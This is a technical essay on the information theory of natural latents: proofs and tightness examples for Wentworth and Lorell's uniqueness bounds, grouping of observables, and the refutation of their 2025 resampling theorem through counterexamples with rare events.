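4. Leave out X1 and X2, which gives Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′. The error of this diagram is H(Λ′|Λ).

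The fourth step drops X1 and X2. The bound still holds because ignoring some of the variables never increases the KL divergence between two distributions. The remaining factorization draws the two copies of Λ′ independently given Λ, so it fits the final diagram exactly. By factorization transfer, the true distribution fits that diagram with an error no larger than the bound.

The mediation error m appears only once because the whole proof uses one diagram. The 2023 proof needed a separate diagram for each observable and merged them with the Frankenstein rule, which counted m twice. The factor of 2 on the redundancy error in the published bound comes only from bounding d1 and d2 by the same value.

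### The same bound from the chain rule

The theorem also has a proof of a few lines that uses no diagrams. It begins by splitting the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ into a part that X1 would leave and a part that X1 would resolve:

H(Λ′|Λ) = H(Λ′|X1,Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|Λ).

The part that X1 would leave is at most d1, since knowing Λ as well as X1 cannot increase the uncertainty. The part that X1 would resolve is what Λ′ reveals about X1, and Λ′ together with X2 reveals at least as much:

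I(Λ′;X1|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′,X2;X1|Λ) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|X2,Λ).

The first term on the right is m. The second is information about Λ′ given X2 and Λ, so it is at most d2. Adding the error terms gives the bound m + d1 + d2.

This inequality is much older than the work on natural latents. When the mediator is a constant, it becomes H(Λ′) ≤ H(Λ′|X1) + H(Λ′|X2) + I(X1;X2), which Makarychev and Makarychev already called "well-known" in their 2005 paper *Conditionally independent random variables*. They also used the version in which every term is conditioned on a further variable. Dropping that variable from the two redundancy terms gives the 2025 theorem. Wentworth and Lorell's contribution is therefore to use the inequality as a guarantee that one agent can translate its variable into another's, and to prove it using only their diagram rules.

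Keeping every term that the short proof discards turns the inequality into an identity:

H(Λ′|Λ) = m + d1 + d2 − I(Λ;Λ′|X1) − I(Λ;Λ′|X2) − I(X1;X2|Λ,Λ′) − H(Λ′|X,Λ).

The four subtracted terms account for all the slack in the bound. The first two measure how much information the mediator adds about the redund when one observable is already known. The third is the dependence that remains between the observables given both latents. The last is noise in the redund that nothing else in the system explains. This noise contributes to both d1 and d2 but appears only once in H(Λ′|Λ).

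If a fresh draw makes the latents independent given X, the noise term becomes H(Λ′|X). Subtracting it from m + d1 + d2 gives the chain-rule version of the bound in the June 2024 addendum, m + r1 + r2 + H(Λ′|X), where r1 and r2 are the stochastic redundancy errors. The addendum's bound is therefore slightly smaller than m + d1 + d2 when the redund is noisy and the latents are independent given X.

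In the example of two agents who round a coin's bias to intervals of width 0.1, with Bob's boundaries halfway between Alice's, Alice's latent is the mediator and Bob's is the redund. By a normal approximation, one batch of 1000 flips leaves about 0.33 bits of uncertainty about Bob's interval. The new bound is then about 1.6 bits, while the old bound is 2.4 bits as published in 2023 and 1.4 bits in its chain-rule version. The true value is 1 bit. Wentworth and Lorell wrote that the deterministic approach "easily yields better bounds", which is true of the published bounds in this example. With equal redundancy errors, the claim is right when the mediation error m is larger than the noise H(Λ′|X) and wrong when it is smaller.

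### Uniqueness in both directions

Each natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, so two natural latents can each take either role in the theorem. With Λ as the mediator and Λ′ as the redund, H(Λ′|Λ) is at most the mediation error of Λ plus the two redundancy errors of Λ′. Exchanging the roles bounds H(Λ|Λ′) by the mediation error of Λ′ plus the two redundancy errors of Λ. The two bounds together use each of the six errors exactly once:

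H(Λ′|Λ) + H(Λ|Λ′) ≤ total error of Λ + total error of Λ′.

The left side is the variation of information, a standard measure of the distance between two variables. The distance between two deterministic natural latents is therefore at most the sum of their total errors.

Each direction is also useful by itself, because it requires the second latent to satisfy only one of the two naturality conditions. A natural latent is approximately a function of every mediator, including very noisy ones, so Wentworth and Lorell call it "minimal". It is also "maximal", because every redund is approximately a function of it.

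One of their examples illustrates both directions. A Markov chain is a process whose next state depends only on its present one. Some chains mix quickly within a region but rarely leave it, so the region is nearly conserved over a period in which all other information about the starting state is lost. Suppose a chain has two equally likely regions and crosses from one to the other with probability 0.01 during the period. Let X1 be the state at the start and X2 the state at the end. Alice's latent is the starting region and Bob's is the final region.

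Both latents are exact mediators, because all the dependence between the two states comes from the regions. X1 determines Alice's latent exactly, but someone who sees only X2 is left with 0.081 bits of uncertainty about it, the entropy of an event with probability 0.01. For Bob's latent, X1 and X2 are swapped. By the theorem, each latent therefore has at most 0.081 bits of entropy given the other. Both conditional entropies equal 0.081 bits, so the bound is tight in both directions.

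As in the stochastic case, Bob may use X1 or X2 alone as his latent, so no guarantee Alice makes for all exact mediators can be smaller than the larger of the redundancy errors d1 and d2. The theorem's bound for exact mediators is d1 + d2, which is at most twice the best possible guarantee.

The theorem compares natural latents but does not prove that any exist. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* shows that a good deterministic latent exists whenever a sufficiently good stochastic one does.

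### The median of a thousand flips

The coin example shows how far the bound can be from the true value. Wentworth and Lorell introduced it in 2023 and kept it in the 2025 paper. The mediator Λ is the coin's bias, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the redund Λ′ is the median of the first of two batches of 1000 flips. Both m and d1 are zero, so we only need to calculate d2, the uncertainty about the first batch's median given the second batch.

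Wentworth and Lorell use a short script to calculate the entropy of the first batch's median given the second batch. The order of the flips does not matter, so the script only needs the number of heads in each batch. With a uniform prior on the bias, the number of heads in the second batch is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1000. For each of these values, the script calculates the probability of every possible number of heads in the first batch and adds up the probabilities of those below 500. This sum gives the probability of each median, and the median's entropy averages 0.058 bits across the values.

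They also give a rough check. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the first median is in doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That happens with probability 0.06, and the median then has roughly 1 bit of entropy, so the total is 0.06 bits.

The bound with separate errors is therefore 0.058 bits, half the published bound of 0.12.

The true entropy requires a different average. For a bias p, the first median is heads if the batch contains at least 500 heads. The probability of this equals the probability that a variable with a Beta(500, 501) distribution falls below p. That distribution is almost exactly normal, with a standard deviation of 0.0158. Averaging the entropy over all values of p means integrating the entropy of this event from p = 0 to p = 1. For a normal distribution, the integral is 2.606 times the standard deviation, which gives 0.0412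 bits. Using the exact standard deviation instead of the usual approximation, 0.5/√1000, changes only the fifth decimal place.

Someone who knows the bias is uncertain about the first median only because of chance variation in the first batch. Someone who has seen only the second batch also faces chance variation in that batch, which is equally large. The standard deviation is therefore greater by a factor of √2, and so is the entropy. The two entropies shrink together as the batches grow, so for large batches the bound with separate errors stays about 41% above the true value. The difference of 0.017 bits is the term I(Λ;Λ′|X2) in the identity, the information the bias adds about the first median for someone who already has the second batch.

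Exchanging the roles of the latents makes the bound useless. Let the mediator be the median of the first batch, and let the redund be the bias rounded to one of ten equal intervals. The batches share about 2.9 bits given the median, and each batch leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the interval, so the bound is about 3.5 bits. This exceeds the interval's entropy without the median, which is only 3.3 bits. The interval's true entropy given the median is about 2.4 bits, since an observer can infer little more from the median than which half of the range contains the bias.

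### Why the constants cannot be smaller

The bound is too large in the coin example, so one might hope for a better theorem. Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss whether the constants 1 and 2 in m + 2d are the best possible, but a small construction is enough to determine this.

Let W, U1 and U2 be independent variables, each with entropy ε. Let X1 = (W, U1) and X2 = (W, U2), so that the observables share W and each has a private part. Let Λ be a constant and let Λ′ = (W, U1, U2). Then:

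- m = I(X1;X2) = H(W) = ε, because W is all that the observables have in common
- d1 = H(Λ′|X1) = H(U2) = ε, because X1 lacks only U2
- d2 = H(Λ′|X2) = H(U1) = ε, because X2 lacks only U1

Because Λ is constant, H(Λ′|Λ) is the joint entropy of all three variables, which is 3ε. The construction therefore attains the published bound of ε + 2ε.

The three entropies do not have to be equal. Choosing them separately can give m, d1 and d2 any non-negative values, and H(Λ′|Λ) still equals m + d1 + d2. Therefore, no valid upper bound that depends only on these three errors can be smaller than their sum for any values of the errors, even if its formula uses products or square roots.

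In the simplest form of the construction, the bound is tight but vacuous, because it equals the whole entropy of Λ′. To make it informative, we can add the same variable V to both observables and both latents, where V has 1000 bits of entropy and is independent of the other variables. None of the errors changes, because both observables and both latents include V. Λ is now V, and Λ′ consists of V, W, U1 and U2. The two latents share 1000 bits, and if ε is 0.01 bits, the theorem limits the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ to 0.03 bits. The bound is now informative and still attains equality.

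Requiring both latents to be natural would not tighten the bound either. In the construction, Λ has no redundancy error, since V appears in both observables, and Λ′ has no mediation error, since it contains everything in X1 and X2. The only other errors are the mediation error of Λ and the two redundancy errors of Λ′, each equal to ε, so both are approximate deterministic natural latents. H(Λ′|Λ) is still 3ε. The total distance between the latents is also 3ε, which equals the sum of their errors, so the symmetric form of the uniqueness theorem is tight as well.

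A smaller bound has to use something else about the system, such as a second mediator. Makarychev and Makarychev show how much a second mediator can lower the bound. Suppose X1 and X2 are fair flips that disagree with probability 3/8. With a constant as the mediator, the theorem bounds the entropy of a redund over these flips by 0.046 + d1 + d2, where 0.046 bits is the information that the flips share. This bound stays above 0.046 however small the redundancy errors d1 and d2 become.

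But the same pair of flips also has two exact mediators, A and B, which are fair flips independent of each other. When A and B agree, X1 and X2 both copy them. When A and B differ, X1 and X2 differ from each other with probability 3/4 and otherwise agree, with both patterns equally likely within each case. Given A alone, each observable matches it with probability 3/4, independently of the other observable, and the same holds for B. The theorem then bounds both H(Λ′|A) and H(Λ′|B) by d1 + d2. Applying it once more, with A and B as the observables and a constant as the mediator, gives

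H(Λ′) ≤ H(Λ′|A) + H(Λ′|B) + I(A;B) ≤ 2(d1 + d2).

For a redund with errors of 0.01 bits each, this lowers the limit from 0.066 to 0.04 bits. It also implies that a redund with no error must be a constant.

Makarychev and Makarychev prove that a chain of such mediators exists for every pair of observables whose probability table does not split into blocks. Each link doubles the bound, so a chain of k links gives H(Λ′) ≤ 2^k (d1 + d2). The chain must get longer as the table gets closer to splitting into blocks. For example, if two fair flips disagree with probability 0.01, then X1 is a redund with an entropy of 1 bit and a single error of 0.081 bits. The factor 2^k must then be at least 12.4, and therefore at least 16. A useful redund exists exactly when the table nearly splits into blocks, so the bound is most informative for systems that have no useful redund.

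### From bits to guesses

A low conditional entropy lets Alice reliably guess her own variable, Λ′, from Bob's, Λ. For each value of Λ, she chooses the most probable value of Λ′. If H(Λ′|Λ) is h bits, her guess is wrong with probability at most h/2. *On an Improvement over Rényi's Equivocation Bound* credits this result to Hellman and Raviv, who published it in 1970.

The proof looks at one value of Λ at a time. Suppose that, given this value, the most probable value of Λ′ has probability q, so guessing it fails with probability 1 − q. If q is at least one half, the entropy is smallest when a single alternative takes all the remaining probability. The entropy is then that of a biased coin, and its curve lies on or above the straight line 2(1 − q), which runs from 0 bits at certainty to 1 bit at even odds. If q is less than one half, the entropy is at least log2(1/q), which is also more than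 2(1 − q). The entropy in bits is therefore at least twice the error probability for every value of Λ, and averaging over the values preserves this bound.

Together with the theorem, this gives

probability of a wrong guess ≤ (m + d1 + d2)/2.

For the median of 1000 flips, the successive estimates are as follows.

| Basis of the estimate | Entropy in bits | Limit on wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Published bound, m + 2d | 0.12 | 5.8% |
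| Bound with separate errors | 0.058 | 2.9% |
| True entropy | 0.041 | 2.1% |

The best guess of the median from the bias is heads if the bias favours heads and tails otherwise. This guess is wrong 1.3% of the time. Half the entropy overestimates that error rate because, given the bias, the median is usually almost certain or has somewhat lopsided odds, and rarely has even odds.

The combined limit is nevertheless the best possible for small errors. Suppose both observables and both latents include the same label. With probability 0.97, the label indicates that there is no coin flip. With probability 0.01 each, it indicates a fair flip whose result goes to both observables, only to X1, or only to X2. Λ is the label alone, and Λ′ is the label and the result of any flip. Then m, d1 and d2 are 0.01 bits each, and H(Λ′|Λ) is 0.03 bits. Someone who knows only Λ has to guess the result of a fair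 flip 3% of the time, so they get Λ′ wrong with probability 0.015, exactly half the sum of the three errors.

Half the entropy, h/2, is a poor upper bound on the error probability when the latents differ by more than 1 bit. With M equally likely values, it equals (log2 M)/2, which exceeds 1 for M above 4, although the true error probability is (M − 1)/M. *On an Improvement over Rényi's Equivocation Bound* proposes 1 − 2^(−h) instead, which is exact for equally likely values and smaller than h/2 once h exceeds 1 bit. Hledík, Sokolowski and Tkačik (2018), in *A Tight Upper Bound on Mutual Information*, describe the best bound that depends on the entropy alone. It is piecewise linear, with h/2 as its first segment, and equals 1 − 2^(−h) wherever h is the base-2 logarithm of a whole number.

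For the agents with offset intervals, the theorem's bound of 1.6 bits implies, by this limit, that the best guess of Bob's interval from Alice's latent is wrong at most 67% of the time. Halving the entropy gives a weaker limit of 80%. The true error rate is 50%. Although the two latents share more than 2 bits of information, each agent's latent only narrows the other's interval to two equally likely candidates.

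## Many observables: a bound that grows with their number

Most systems have more than two parts, such as the many chunks of a gas or a thousand rolls of a die. "Each one alone" and "all but one" mean the same thing for two observables but differ for three or more. The choice between them then determines whether the uniqueness bound depends on the number of observables, n.

### Weak and strong redundancy

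Let X¬j stand for all the observables except Xj. A latent Λ′ is weakly redundant if every X¬j gives it, and strongly redundant if every single Xj does. Each condition has a stochastic and a deterministic error:

| | Stochastic error | Deterministic error |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | I(Λ′;Xj\|X¬j) | H(Λ′\|X¬j) |
| Strong | I(Λ′;X¬j\|Xj) | H(Λ′\|Xj) |

The bicycle example changed along with the definition. In their March 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell required only weak redundancy, meaning that the bicycle's colour must remain recognizable when any one pixel is hidden.

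Statistical averages usually have only the weak property. A reader of the 2023 post asked how a natural latent could capture the claim that women tend to be nicer than men, since you can't learn this from one woman and one man. The reply was that the averages over a large sample barely change when any one person is removed. Recovering them from a single person would require something closer to a universal generalization.

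The strong error can be much larger than the weak error. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, a post from June 2024, tests a normally distributed quantity with variance 1 and 24 measurements of it, each with independent noise of variance 1/4. The precision of an estimate (one over its variance) starts at 1 and rises by 4 with each measurement, so it is 5 after one, 93 after 23 and 97 after all 24. The strong error is therefore ½ log2(97/5), or 2.14 bits, and the weak error is ½ log2(97/93), or 0.030 bits.

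Alice's guarantee requires only the weak condition if Bob's latent must make all n observables independent. Bob could use X¬j as his latent, because only one observable then remains uncertain, so Alice's latent must be recoverable from every X¬j. It need not be recoverable from every Xj, because with three or more observables Bob generally can't use a single observable as his latent, since the others may still depend on one another.

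### Where the factor of n comes from

The general theorem in the 2023 post uses weak redundancy, and its proof follows the one for two observables. Let m now be the error of the diagram with arrows from Λ to all n observables, r the largest weak stochastic error of Λ′, and s again the dependence between the latents given X. For each j, one stitches the mediation diagram to the diagram in which X¬j gives Λ′, with an error of at most m + r + s. After the same added arrows and reordering as before, Xj has Λ as its only parent, but the other observables may still have arrows from Λ′. Removing the arrows to all n observables takes n such diagrams, and the Frankenstein rule adds up their errors:

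I(Λ′;X|Λ) ≤ n(m + r + s).

When n = 2, the general bound equals the earlier bound of 2(m + r + s). Wentworth and Lorell called the general bound "somewhat unimpressive" because it grows with the size of the system.

The chain rule again gives a smaller bound. Take the observables one at a time, and consider what Λ′ reveals about Xj given Λ and the earlier observables. This is at most the dependence between Xj and the later observables, plus what Λ′ would still reveal about Xj if all the others were known. The dependence is at most m, and it is zero for the last observable, which has none after it. The other part is at most rj + s, where rj is the weak error for Xj. In total,

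I(Λ′;X|Λ) ≤ (n − 1)m + r1 + ... + rn + ns.

This bound still grows with n, and two small examples show that it must. Let the first n − 1 observables be independent fair coin flips, and let the last record whether the number of heads is even. Each observable can be computed from the others, so the complete record X is a weak redund with no error. A constant has a mediation error m of only 1 bit, but it leaves all n − 1 bits of X unexplained, which is exactly (n − 1)m.

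For the redundancy errors, suppose the n observables are independent, each with entropy ε. A constant is then an exact mediator, and the complete record of the observables has a weak redundancy error of ε for each one. The record contains nε bits, the sum of those errors. Giving each observable one component from each of the two examples attains the whole bound with s = 0. A better proof therefore cannot remove the dependence on n while the theorem relies on weak redundancy.

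### Any two groups are enough

In the same post, Wentworth and Lorell suggested the stronger condition that either half of the system gives the redund Λ′. One can then treat the halves as two observables and use the bounds for two. The notation in the June 2024 addendum allows for this by stating redundancy for the subsets in a partition of X. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* calls grouping the observables into two or three chunks "the usual trick" for turning weak redundancy into strong.

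The groups do not have to be halves. For any two groups A and B with no observable in common, the 2025 theorem gives

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(XA;XB|Λ) + H(Λ′|XA) + H(Λ′|XB).

The first term is at most m, since merging observables or ignoring some of them cannot increase the mediation error. Under strong redundancy each group can be a single observable, so any two observables are enough and the bound does not depend on n. Additional observables can lower the bound but cannot raise it, because Alice can pick the pair that makes it smallest.

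One observable is not enough. A constant is trivially a mediator for X1 alone, and X1 determines itself, but the constant gives no information about X1.

With stochastic errors, the two groups together must cover all the observables, because the conclusion is about the whole of X. X1 and X¬1 meet this requirement. Neither group's redundancy error exceeds the largest strong error, so the bound is m plus twice that error plus 2s, and n again does not appear in it.

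The September 2025 paper adopts strong redundancy, and its bound of m + 2d applies to any number of observables. Yet in an example with 1000 rolls of a biased die, Wentworth and Lorell warn that their bound scales with n. They also describe redundancy as any 999 rolls giving about the same estimate of the bias, which is the weak condition. The same passage appears in the March paper, whose theorem used weak redundancy, so it is probably a leftover.

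The advice in that passage, to treat the first 500 and the last 500 rolls as two observables, is still sound for the new theorem, but for a different reason. A single roll gives very little information about the bias, so the individual rolls are far from satisfying strong redundancy. Two large groups come much closer.

### Two thousand flips

A coin example shows how much grouping can matter. Let the coin's bias be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, let the observables be 2000 flips, and let Λ′ record whether the bias exceeds one half. If the mediator Λ is the bias itself, the flips are independent given Λ, so m = 0. The bias also determines Λ′, so the true value of H(Λ′|Λ) is zero.

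A version of the 2025 bound for weak redundancy follows from the chain-rule bound above. The sum rj + s equals H(Λ′|X¬j) − H(Λ′|X,Λ), and substituting this gives

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ (n − 1)m + H(Λ′|X¬1) + ... + H(Λ′|X¬n).

After N flips, Λ′ is uncertain only if the frequency of heads is close to one half. By the same normal approximation as for the median, the remaining uncertainty averages 2.606 × 0.5/√N = 1.303/√N bits, which is 0.0291 bits after 1999 flips. Summing this over the 2000 choices of the missing flip gives a bound of 58 bits on a variable that holds only one bit.

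Splitting the flips into two halves gives a much smaller bound of 0.082 bits, because each batch of 1000 flips leaves 0.0412 bits of uncertainty. Equal halves are the best split into two groups, since making them unequal raises 1.303/√N more for the smaller group than it lowers it for the larger. Using only two single flips would give a useless bound of 1.6 bits, because each flip leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty.

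The missing flips account for only about 0.015 of the 58 bits, because each flip adds only about 0.000007 bits of information about Λ′ to what the other 1999 provide. The rest comes from uncertainty about Λ′ that would remain even after all 2000 flips, which the bound counts 2000 times. In this example, that uncertainty equals the dependence s between the latents, because knowing the bias would remove it.

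Redrawing Λ′ from its distribution given the flips makes s zero. As in the June 2024 addendum, the remaining uncertainty H(Λ′|X) then enters the bound only once. The table compares the two bounds, in bits, for different numbers of equal groups, using weak redundancy over the groups.

| Number of groups | Bound on H(Λ′\|Λ), original Λ′ | Bound on H(Λ′\|Λ), redrawn Λ′ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.082 | 0.053 |
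| 10 | 0.31 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 0.044 |
| 2000 | 58 | 0.044 |
| True value | 0 | 0.041 |

For the redrawn latent, the bound is slightly better without grouping and comes close to the true value. The true value is no longer zero, because the redraw sometimes lands on the wrong side of one half when the coin is nearly fair.

Grouping also makes the bound larger in the example that Wentworth and Lorell use to recommend it, where the latent is the bias itself. They call the bound for the ungrouped rolls "quite poor" and expect grouping to give a much better one. For 1000 flips of a coin and a redrawn bias, each flip adds about 0.00072 bits to what the others reveal, so the ungrouped bound is 0.72 bits. The two halves have redundancy errors of half a bit each, so the grouped bound is 1 bit. For the 24 noisy measurements, the weak errors add up to 0.73 bits, while two groups of twelve have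 errors of 0.49 bits each, or 0.99 in all.

Diminishing returns explain these results. If the observables are independent given the redund, each one adds less information the more of the others an observer has. The weak error measures what an observable adds when all the others are known, which is the least it can add. The error then shrinks about as fast as n grows, so multiplying it by n is harmless.

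Grouping helps with the other terms. It replaces (n − 1)m with at most m, which matters whenever the mediator is imperfect, and it includes s twice instead of n times. It also reduces how many times the deterministic bound includes uncertainty that no data in the system would remove.

### Who chooses the groups

These errors have no value until someone chooses the observables. A reader of the 2023 post imagined taking one doughnut from each of three boxes. All three boxes have the same ratio of big to small doughnuts, but only the first two have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate. The reader asked whether the extra correlation between the first two doughnuts rules out a natural latent over all three. Another commenter proposed splitting each doughnut into its size and its flavour, which would leave a latent for the sizes but none for the flavours. The commenter worried, though, that searching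 for convenient splits would find a latent in almost any collection of objects.

A further reply under Wentworth and Lorell's post argued that the causal structure of the world naturally divides it into small regions of space and time. An agent has to accept some of this division because its sensors occupy particular places, though the reply conceded that agents can still make the regions coarser or finer. A later review of the post listed the problem as a limitation of the theory, because the posts do not explain how to separate the observables from a general stream of data.

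Both 2025 papers also assume that Alice and Bob can agree on some way to divide X into groups. This assumption is fairly mild if Bob's latent makes all the individual flips nearly independent, because the mediation error between any two groups is then at most his total m. Alice can therefore choose the groups that suit her redund without consulting him.

If Bob's latent is a mediator only for his own groups, the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose two unrelated coins are each flipped 2000 times. Bob puts all the flips of one coin in one group and all the flips of the other in a second group. The groups are independent, so a constant is an exact natural latent for him. Alice puts the first 1000 flips of both coins in one group and the last 1000 of both in the other, and her latent is the pair of biases, suitably rounded. Her groups share about 3.9 bits for each coin. Bob's constant therefore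 has a mediation error of about 7.8 bits over her groups, and it contains no information about either bias.

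## The resampling theorem of 2025: a factor of nine that proved wrong

The 2025 uniqueness theorem gives no useful bound for noisy latents such as a coin's exact bias. Wentworth and Lorell therefore wanted to show that a deterministic natural latent can replace any stochastic one with only a small increase in error. They offered a bounty for a proof in April 2025 and published their own that August. Its first step was a theorem that redrawing a latent from a single observable increases the error by a factor of at most nine. The theorem is false, and no larger factor would make it true.

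### Redrawing a latent from one observable

In the 2023 theorem, one redraws a latent from its distribution given all the observables, which leaves its errors unchanged. In the August theorem, one ignores X1 and, for each value of X2, draws a new latent Λ* from P[Λ|X2] with fresh randomness. In the bathroom example, one looks only at the goose bumps and draws a temperature from the range that would produce them.

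Once X2 is known, X1 adds nothing about Λ*, so the redundancy error I(Λ*;X1|X2) is exactly zero. The other redundancy error, I(Λ*;X2|X1), is harder to control. Intuitively it should stay small. If the two observables hold nearly the same information about Λ, a draw based on X2 should look much like a draw based on X1 or on both. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, called this claim "surprisingly tricky to prove" and gave it a definite bound:

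if I(Λ;X1|X2) ≤ ε and I(Λ;X2|X1) ≤ ε, then I(Λ*;X2|X1) ≤ 9ε.

They also assumed that every combination of values of X1, X2 and Λ has positive probability, to rule out infinite divergences.

### Where the nine comes from

The first of the proof's three steps reduces the problem to very small errors. Let Γ equal Λ with probability p, and otherwise let it be a blank symbol that Λ never takes. A blank carries no information about the observables, so each error of Γ is exactly p times the corresponding error of Λ. The error after redrawing is also multiplied by p. This construction therefore turns any counterexample into another with arbitrarily small errors and the same ratio between them, so it seemed enough to prove the theorem for arbitrarily small errors.

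The second step replaces the KL divergence with the squared Hellinger distance, H²(P,Q) = Σ(√P − √Q)². This is the ordinary squared distance between two points whose coordinates are the square roots of the probabilities. For each outcome, let t = (√P − √Q)/√P be the relative difference between the square roots. Then ln(P/Q) = −2 ln(1 − t), and expanding the logarithm gives, in units of natural logarithms (nats),

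D(P || Q) = Σ P (2t + t² + (2/3)t³ + ...).

Since P and Q both sum to 1, ΣP·2t equals ΣPt², so the first two terms add up to 2ΣPt², which is 2H². If the remaining terms are negligible, the KL divergence is twice the squared Hellinger distance.

The third step is geometry. On this approximation, the premises put P[Λ|X] within a distance of √(ε/2) of both P[Λ|X1] and P[Λ|X2], on a root-mean-square average over X. The conclusion concerns the distance between P[Λ|X2], the distribution that produces Λ*, and P[Λ*|X1], the best prediction of Λ* from X1 alone. Wentworth and Lorell connect the two by a path with three legs:

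1. From P[Λ|X2] to P[Λ|X], the distance is at most √(ε/2) by the first premise.
2. From P[Λ|X] to P[Λ|X1], it is at most √(ε/2) by the second premise.
3. From P[Λ|X1] to P[Λ*|X1], it is again at most √(ε/2). Averaging P[Λ|X] over X2 for a fixed X1 gives P[Λ|X1], and averaging P[Λ|X2] in the same way gives P[Λ*|X1]. Averaging cannot increase the mean squared distance between two distributions, so this leg is no longer than the first.

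The whole path is at most 3√(ε/2) long. Squaring this and doubling it gives 9ε.

Wentworth and Lorell hoped to lower the factor to 4. The first two legs only connect P[Λ|X2] with P[Λ|X1], so a direct bound of √(ε/2) on the distance between those two distributions would shorten the path to two legs.

### Two correct steps that do not fit together

Jeremy Gillen was uneasy about the scaling step from the start and commented under the post that it "feels like magic". Wentworth replied that they had been looking for ways to transform one latent into another, and that scaling was almost the first transformation they tried. They had already worked out the Hellinger argument for small errors, so scaling seemed to extend it to the general case.

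Gillen and Alfred Harwood later went through the proof, hoping to improve its constant. They recall that they found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours and spent several more days confirming it. They reported the flaw in October 2025.

Scaling multiplies P and Q by the same factor p for every outcome except the blank. This multiplies both √P − √Q and √P by √p, so the relative difference t stays the same. Every term of the series therefore shrinks at the same rate. The third-order term remains the same fraction of the total however small the errors become, so dropping it is no more accurate than it was before scaling.

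The approximation needs Q/P to be close to 1 for each outcome that matters. The August post had argued that the approximation was safe because a small KL divergence implies a small Hellinger distance. That implication is correct, but two distributions with a small Hellinger distance can still give a rare outcome probabilities whose ratio is far from 1.

Wentworth and Lorell at first doubted that the problem was fatal, because the third-order term has a factor of P and still goes to zero. But the terms they kept go to zero just as quickly. They accepted the objection after checking the code and the algebra.

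The failure affects the premises and the conclusion differently. Each outcome contributes P ln(P/Q) − P + Q to the KL divergence, and the last two terms cancel when summed over all outcomes. If Q is 1000 times P, this contribution is 0.53 times its Hellinger approximation. If P is 1000 times Q, it is 3.15 times the approximation, and the multiple grows without limit as Q shrinks. The approximation is therefore at most twice the true divergence, but it can be a tiny fraction of it.

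Overestimating by a factor of two has little effect on the premises. A KL divergence in nats is never smaller than the squared Hellinger distance, so each leg of the path is at most √ε long, with no approximation needed. The same geometric argument then bounds the mean squared Hellinger distance between P[Λ|X2] and P[Λ*|X1] by 9ε, for errors of any size. But the theorem's conclusion requires a bound on a KL divergence, and no constant multiple of the squared Hellinger distance provides one in general.

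### One rare event breaks the bound

A small example shows the failure. Let X2 record whether an alarm sounds, which happens with probability 0.01. Let X1 record whether a warning light comes on, which happens half the time when the alarm sounds and never otherwise. The latent Λ is a copy of X1.

Since X1 determines Λ, the mediation error and I(Λ;X2|X1) are both zero. The only nonzero error is I(Λ;X1|X2), which is 0.01 bits because the light determines the outcome of a fair coin flip when the alarm sounds.

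Redrawing the latent from X2 gives Λ*, which is a fair coin flip if the alarm sounds and 0 if it does not. An observer who sees that the light is off gives Λ* = 1 a probability of 0.0025, because the alarm is probably silent. If the alarm did sound, the true probability is 0.5, so the observer's estimate is far too low. The resulting error, I(Λ*;X2|X1), is 0.020 bits, about twice the original error.

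For a rare alarm with probability δ, the ratio of the new error to the old one is approximately ¼ log2(1/δ) + 0.36. It has no upper limit:

| Probability of the alarm | New error divided by original error |
|---|---|
| 10^−2 | 2.0 |
| 10^−6 | 5.3 |
| 10^−12 | 10.3 |
| 10^−90 | 75 |

Some combinations in this example have probability zero, which the theorem does not allow. Giving each of them a small enough positive probability satisfies the assumption and changes the errors as little as one likes.

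The ratio grows slowly in this example, passing 9 only when the alarm sounds less than once in about 25 billion trials. But the theorem assumes nothing about mediation, and latents that are poor mediators can violate the bound at far less extreme probabilities. Let X2 be a fair coin flip, and let X1 be a record of it that shows heads as tails once in 100,000 heads and always shows tails correctly. Let Λ be 1 with probability 0.01 when X1 shows heads, and 0 otherwise. Redrawing Λ from X2 then multiplies its redundancy error by about 11.5.

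A more complicated function of ε could not replace 9ε either. Consider N independent alarms, each with its own light, and let Λ be a copy of all the lights. The errors of the separate alarm-light pairs add up. If each alarm sounds with probability 0.01/N, the original error is 0.01 bits for every N, but the error after redrawing grows without limit, as the logarithm of N. It takes some 250 million alarms for it to exceed nine times the original error.

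The theorem fails even if we can choose which observable to redraw from. With a single alarm, redrawing from X1 returns Λ unchanged, but both choices fail if we add a second, independent alarm and light, so that X1 records the first light and the second alarm, and X2 records the first alarm and the second light. If Λ is a copy of both lights, redrawing from either observable corrupts one of the copies.

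### Counterexamples mistaken for rounding errors

Harwood and Gillen's first published counterexample had a new redundancy error more than ten times the larger of the two original errors. They also offered a counterexample that took mediation into account, with a stated ratio of 9.77. In the discussion under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, another participant calculated a ratio of about 3.4 for the same counterexample. The figures differ because 9.77 compares the new error with the largest of the three original errors, while 3.4 compares it with their sum.

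Even the smaller figure was a surprise, because Wentworth and Lorell's numerical search in August had suggested that the new error would never be much more than the sum of the three original errors. They then made the probabilities in the counterexample much more extreme, down to about 10^−90, and found that the violation grew steadily. Harwood and Gillen replied with an example in which the ratio goes to infinity.

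Both pairs had seen such cases earlier and dismissed them. Wentworth and Lorell's searches had found apparent violations with nearly all the probability on one outcome, which they attributed to numerical error. The other pair had only been looking for numerical support for a smaller constant, and one of them spent a full day looking for a bug in their code before considering that the result might be real.

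The suspicion was reasonable. Ordinary floating-point numbers keep about 16 significant digits, so a computer stores 1 − 10^−90 as exactly 1. Some of the errors that Harwood and Gillen got from the numerical library NumPy were rounding errors. They switched to SymPy, which can calculate to any chosen precision, but found a bug in it that occasionally discarded digits without warning. They ended up using Mathematica.

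The August search had other weaknesses as evidence. It was meant to find the largest new error for each sum of the two original redundancy errors. Wentworth and Lorell read a maximum ratio of about 4 off the steepest part of the resulting curve, and in the solutions with that ratio one original error was five to ten times the other. They took this as a sign that the true factor was below 9. But their scaling step implies that the highest achievable ratio can never fall as the errors shrink. The worst cases therefore lie near zero error, where tiny probabilities make numerical optimization hardest.

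### The deterministic theorem that fell with it

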